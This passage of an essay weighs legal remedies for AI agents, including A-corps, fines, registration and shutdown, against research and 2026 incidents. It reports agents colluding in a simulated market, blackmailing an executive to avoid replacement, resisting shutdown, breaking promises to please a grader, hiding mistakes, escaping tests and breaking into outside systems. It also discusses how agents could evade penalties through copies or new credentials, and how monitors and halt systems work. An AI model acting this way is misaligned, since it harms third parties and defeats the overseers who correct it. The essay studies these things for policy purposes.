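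Arbel and colleagues have a partial reply, because they think AI agents already pursue goals that differ from their users' goals. Human agents have bank accounts too, and the law manages this by requiring them to disclose and hand over side payments. But giving a budget to an AI agent that previously had no use for money would give it a new motive to cheat. Pearson also worries that an agent might treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule. An agent trained never to deceive customers might start doing so whenever the expected fine was smaller than the gain.

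An agent that values its freedom or survival has a reason to resist shutdown. Arbel and colleagues hope to weaken that motive by making the A-corp the thing that survives. If the owner switches off one copy, the company keeps its property and contracts, and other copies can carry on with its goals. Arbel and colleagues concede that a copy might also protect its own existence. The resource constraint thesis makes this concession more serious. Under that thesis, fines can deter an agent because almost any goal gives it a reason to protect its money. If that is right, almost any goal also gives it a reason to keep running, and therefore to resist shutdown.

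Pearson thinks fines are safer than threats of shutdown because an agent that pays a fine can keep operating legally, while one that expects shutdown has little to lose and might take the company's money with it. Repeated shutdowns could also select for the agents best at evading them, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, and the surviving agents could copy themselves. The suspension Rajagopalan proposes carries that risk too, although a suspended agent may have the prospect of returning.

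Researchers who worry about conflict between humans and AI systems disagree about whether AI systems should be allowed to hold money. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that under present law each side's best strategy is to disempower the other, and that letting AI systems own property and make contracts would give them something to gain from peace. After a workshop in August 2026, the newsletter AI Frontiers set out ways to restrict agents' access to the financial system, so that a rogue agent could not acquire large sums. An A-corp would give a court something to seize, but the agent could spend the money until the court acted.

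### Copies and new credentials

An AI agent facing a penalty could copy itself and start again under a new name. Arbel and colleagues answer that the copy would leave its money behind. They compare a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to DNA in a test tube, because the weights do nothing until a computer runs them. The copy would therefore need computing power, and sellers would rather deal with a registered A-corp that they can sue. If the original agent pays for the copy's computing power, it has less to spend on itself.

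Fines are harder to evade than suspensions, because a fine stays with the company that holds the money, wherever the software goes. Suspension cancels a credential, which prevents very little if the owner can register the same software again soon after. A registrar would have to refuse the owner as well as the old number, and check whether a supposedly new agent was the old one under a different name. Pearson points out that insurers have the same difficulty, because they set premiums partly by past losses, and an agent with a new identity no longer has its old record attached.

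An agent could also divide its money among several companies in advance. Suppose an A-corp with $100,000 could gain $20,000 from a fraud but faced a one-in-four chance that a court would take everything it owned. The expected loss of $25,000 is enough to deter it. If the same AI managers split the money equally among ten A-corps and use one of them for the fraud, that company has only $10,000 to lose, and the expected loss falls to $2,500. Arbel and colleagues reply that each new company costs money to register and fund, and that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Pearson doubts that this would hold back an AI agent with no internal operations to disrupt. A minimum asset requirement of the kind Shavell studied would help more, if it applied to every A-corp.

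### Companies with nothing in them

Rajagopalan's main objection to personhood is that a victim might win a case against an AI agent and have nothing to collect. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, personhood on its own would supply "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". The caption is the heading of a lawsuit, which names the parties. The AI agent could be named as a defendant, but it might have no money and nobody to appear for it in court.

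The A-corp goes beyond bare personhood because it has a human owner and can hold property. But Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so the owner normally risks only what she invested. If she invests $500 and the agent does $80,000 of damage, the victim may recover only $500. They note that courts can "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital or is a cover for fraud, and that an owner who was personally negligent remains liable. Victims are therefore worst off when nobody was at fault. Strict liability would make the owner pay them the full $80,000 instead of $500. Werbach's scheme could have the same gap if standard registration limits a deployer's liability, because only full registration requires a bond.

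Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations" relies on people more than Milei's speeches suggest. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that human shareholders would be optional, but even the most autonomous type of company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The bill would leave open who pays for harm the company does years later. Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reports that the bill returned to committee debate in the Senate in August 2026.

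Idaho, by contrast, has barred AI systems from personhood. In an email reproduced in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Senator Nichols said one reason was to protect individual accountability. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can get the practical benefits of personhood by attributing an AI system's conduct to the humans responsible for it. Where such a human exists, this is simpler than creating a company. But a ban on personhood doesn't provide a defendant when no responsible human exists, and victims may then be able to claim only from a fund or a bond.

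### Agents that nobody registers

All these schemes work best on operators who are willing to register. Voluntary registration, which Werbach proposes, will mainly attract firms that a court could have found anyway. Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually have to require registration. They would also place duties on the other party to a transaction. For example, a business that fails to check an agent's credentials would share liability for the harm. Rajagopalan borrows from the law of the sea, where a ship without a nationality is open to enforcement for that reason alone. An unregistered AI agent would be a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful", in a phrase Pearson quotes, and every law-abiding provider could refuse to serve it.

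Computing power is the obvious place to check registration, because every agent needs it and a few large companies rent out much of it. The check would miss anyone who runs a freely available model on their own machines. An agent could also pay a person to open a bank account for it, and if that person had little money, victims would again be suing someone who couldn't pay. Pearson also notes a circularity. If an ownerless agent must post capital to register, it has to borrow the money or earn it while unregistered, and an agent that has earned it has already shown that it can operate without registration.

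Pearson nevertheless thinks registration is worthwhile, because each provider that complies makes it harder for an agent to operate unregistered, and wealth is less useful to an agent that can't buy property or enforce a contract. This pressure applies only to agents that want to trade, since an agent that gets its processing power by breaking into other people's computers doesn't have to show anyone its credentials.

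## What the evidence shows about penalties, shutdown and pressure on firms

Kolt doubts that fines would deter AI agents, but Arbel and colleagues expect an agent to protect any money it needs. Researchers have begun to test this by fining AI agents in simulated markets and by telling them they will be replaced. Kolt's preferred remedy also assumes that firms take more care when they bear the consequences. The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence on that, but they are harder to interpret than experiments.

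### Penalties announced to an AI agent

The easiest way to threaten an AI agent is to write the threat into its prompt. In *Prompting Science Report 3* (August 2025), Meincke and colleagues gave language models difficult exam questions and either offered to tip them or threatened them. Neither approach made the models reliably more accurate overall, though the answers to individual questions sometimes changed. This is only weak evidence about deterrence, because a threat can't give a model knowledge it lacks and the models had nothing to gain by misbehaving.

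A better test needs a setting where misconduct is profitable. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of two competing firms that sell the same two products. In each round, the agents choose how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises (a Cournot market). The agents can't send each other messages, but they see past prices, quantities and profits. They can keep profits high by dividing the market so that each firm concentrates on one product. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that language models do this without being told to collude.

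Some agents in the experiment had no rules against collusion, and others had a written ban in their prompts. A third group faced a program that monitored the market and imposed penalties. It first issued a warning, then fined firms 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and could then suspend them for several rounds. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced their fines.

The fines follow the logic of Becker's model. Suppose a firm earns $1,000 a round by dividing the market and would earn $800 by competing. A 35% fine costs it $350, so collusion stops paying once the program catches it more than about 57% of the time. If the fine takes the whole $1,000, that threshold falls to 20%.

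Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 simulations under each set of rules, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six combinations. They graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The average grade was 3.1 with no rules, 3.0 with the written ban and 1.8 with penalties. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rules, 44% with the ban and 5.6% with penalties. All six combinations colluded less under the penalties. GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than with no rules.

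This is good evidence that fines can change the conduct of an AI agent whose task is to make money, as Lemley and Casey expected of their day-trading program. It doesn't show whether a fine would influence an agent with a different goal, such as a parole program.

Even for these agents, the threat alone was often not enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, which means many agents broke the rules before they changed their behavior, if they changed it at all. The notices also explained how to return to good standing. The main comparison has no group that received notices without fines, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer and more frequent instructions.

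Detection was also unusually easy because every firm's output was public, unlike a broker's secret commission. The program looked for collusion using the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to evaluate it. An agent that learned to stay just below the program's thresholds would therefore have appeared to stop colluding, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds.

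Public warnings did not test reputation, because the firms in this market had no clients who could leave and no partners who could refuse to deal with them. Testing Klein and Leffler's reputation mechanism would require agents that choose whom to trade with and remember who cheated.

### Penalties in training

Unlike a legal penalty, a penalty in training changes the model's weights. Suppose a shopping agent sometimes hides the fact that a shop has paid for its recommendation. If a court announces a fine, that only adds information to the agent's prompt, which may or may not affect what it does. A developer can instead run the model through thousands of practice purchases, give it a lower score whenever it hides a payment, and adjust its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This can work even if the model never predicts the low score. But only someone who controls the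 weights can do it, so a court seeking this remedy would have to order the developer to retrain the model.

Retraining may not teach the intended lesson, as Lemley and Casey's drone illustrates. A model might learn to be honest, or it might learn to do whatever its grader (the automated process that scores it) seems to reward. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what models believed about the grader.

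Researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and for the other they described the reverse. Each copy then faced coding tasks it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

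The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests that more training made the model much more responsive to what it had learned about the grader.

An agent like this is sensitive to consequences, but it responds to a score, so a fine would influence it only if someone tied the fine to that score or if the agent treated whoever imposed the fine as another grader. The second possibility is plausible, because Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a kind of grader. They also warn that such a model may behave badly when nobody is checking. Penalising it in training might only teach it more about when someone is checking.

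The experiment is a limited guide to products on sale, because the versions of o3 had no safety training and the researchers had implanted false beliefs in them. Both sets of documents also made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The widening gap is therefore better evidence than any single percentage.

Models have also shown signs of concealment outside experiments. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models tried to hide mistakes and invent missing data while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol. An unreleased model also put instructions to ignore developer messages in 27 summaries of its own work. These cases can't show whether earlier penalties taught the models to hide things, but concealment makes detection less likely whatever its cause.

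### The prospect of replacement

The threat of dismissal disciplines a human agent who wants to keep the job. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study, Lynch and colleagues tested how AI agents react to the prospect of being replaced. They placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, gave each a harmless business goal, and let it read and send email. In some versions, the model learned that the company was about to replace it. In others, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal.

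Models from every developer tested sometimes acted against the company when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal. Some blackmailed an executive, which Claude Opus 4 did in 96% of runs in one version of the experiment. Several models used blackmail even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced this behavior but didn't eliminate it. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter et al., 2025) found similar behavior with much less at stake. Several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to.

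In both experiments, some agents resisted. That makes it hard to claim that AI agents are always indifferent to dismissal, and it supports Kolt's worry that a capable agent might resist termination. But it doesn't show that dismissal can't discipline an AI agent. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's account, a worker behaves well because good behaviour saves the job. Lynch and colleagues' fictional companies had already decided to replace the model, and working harder would not have changed that. A fairer test would tell the agent that it could stay as long as it followed the rules.

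The Cournot experiment comes closer to that, because a firm could avoid suspension by competing. But the program suspended firms only 12 times in 90 runs, too few to separate the effect of suspension from that of the fines.

Lynch and colleagues also used artificial scenarios that gave the models few options besides misconduct, and they had seen no such behaviour in real use when they published. But the tests could also understate misconduct, since Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may react differently.

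In practice, developers withdraw misbehaving models without first trying to deter them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then used those failures to design new tests and improve the model's alignment. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. This is disablement, which works whether or not the prospect of it affects the model's behavior, provided the developer acts in time.

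OpenAI was slow to stop a training job on 20 September 2026, when an agent in a supposedly offline environment sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the job. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had required staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm.

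OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. That figure doesn't include the time somebody takes to decide. If the system itself fails, the output also stops. The system covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure, so it can't stop a copy running on somebody else's computer.

### What happened to the firms

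Kolt's approach needs consequences to reach the firms behind AI agents, and some reached OpenAI after the July attack on Hugging Face. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports experts' estimates that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, on its newest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and extended its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

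Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion and reconstruct what had happened. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He later told Fortune that keeping a close watch on agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". This remark was a reputational sanction, though a mild one for a break-in.

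The attack may have frightened OpenAI into taking more care, but the company also had another reason to stop. On 7 August it had determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and its own safety policy committed it to pausing development at that threshold. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the attack had made them more urgent. A company has some interest in presenting its caution as voluntary, and the dates alone can't settle how much each reason mattered.

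*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and breached other organisations. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* refers to Anthropic's statement that Claude had hacked three companies. Yet Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI did, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Firms evidently respond differently to public embarrassment, though the incidents may have differed in seriousness, so the comparison is rough.

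The Medicare breach shows how much enforcement depends on detection. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the responsible agency's inbox for public tips on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

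The agency's staff then had to confirm the weakness and repair it. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached patients' records. The company faced mainly political and reputational consequences. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly criticised its response. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new safeguards. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White) presents these as an attempt to restore confidence. That may be right, but OpenAI had announced a major tightening of its safeguards in August, before Australia made the breach public.

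The agency learned of the breach because OpenAI reported it. If a firm expects a heavy penalty for an incident nobody else has noticed, it has a reason to keep quiet, unless staying silent is itself a breach, as it was for the disloyal director in *Item Software v. Fassihi*. In September OpenAI promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, told Fried and Sabin that it was publishing them voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standards.

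OpenAI shows signs of being more careful now. It used to concentrate its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, but now monitors all use of its frontier models in research. The Medicare breach went unrecorded for weeks, whereas the monitoring system detected the September incident within minutes. After that incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. But Fried and Sabin report that, according to many security experts, basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Chen partly agreed, blaming both missing controls and models that had improved faster than expected. The risk of losing money and customers had not been enough to make OpenAI put those controls in place beforehand.

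Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. The company acted on its own standards and took the loss before the model could harm customers. It released a successor in November, so the setback was fairly short.

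Voluntary restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a safety pause with rival laboratories, but notes that agreement may be difficult. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Such a legal requirement would at least place the burden on every developer it covered.

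In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena forces a company to spend money on lawyers and hand over evidence, but it isn't a finding of wrongdoing and compensates nobody. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Anthropic made this prediction before the agency had penalised anyone.
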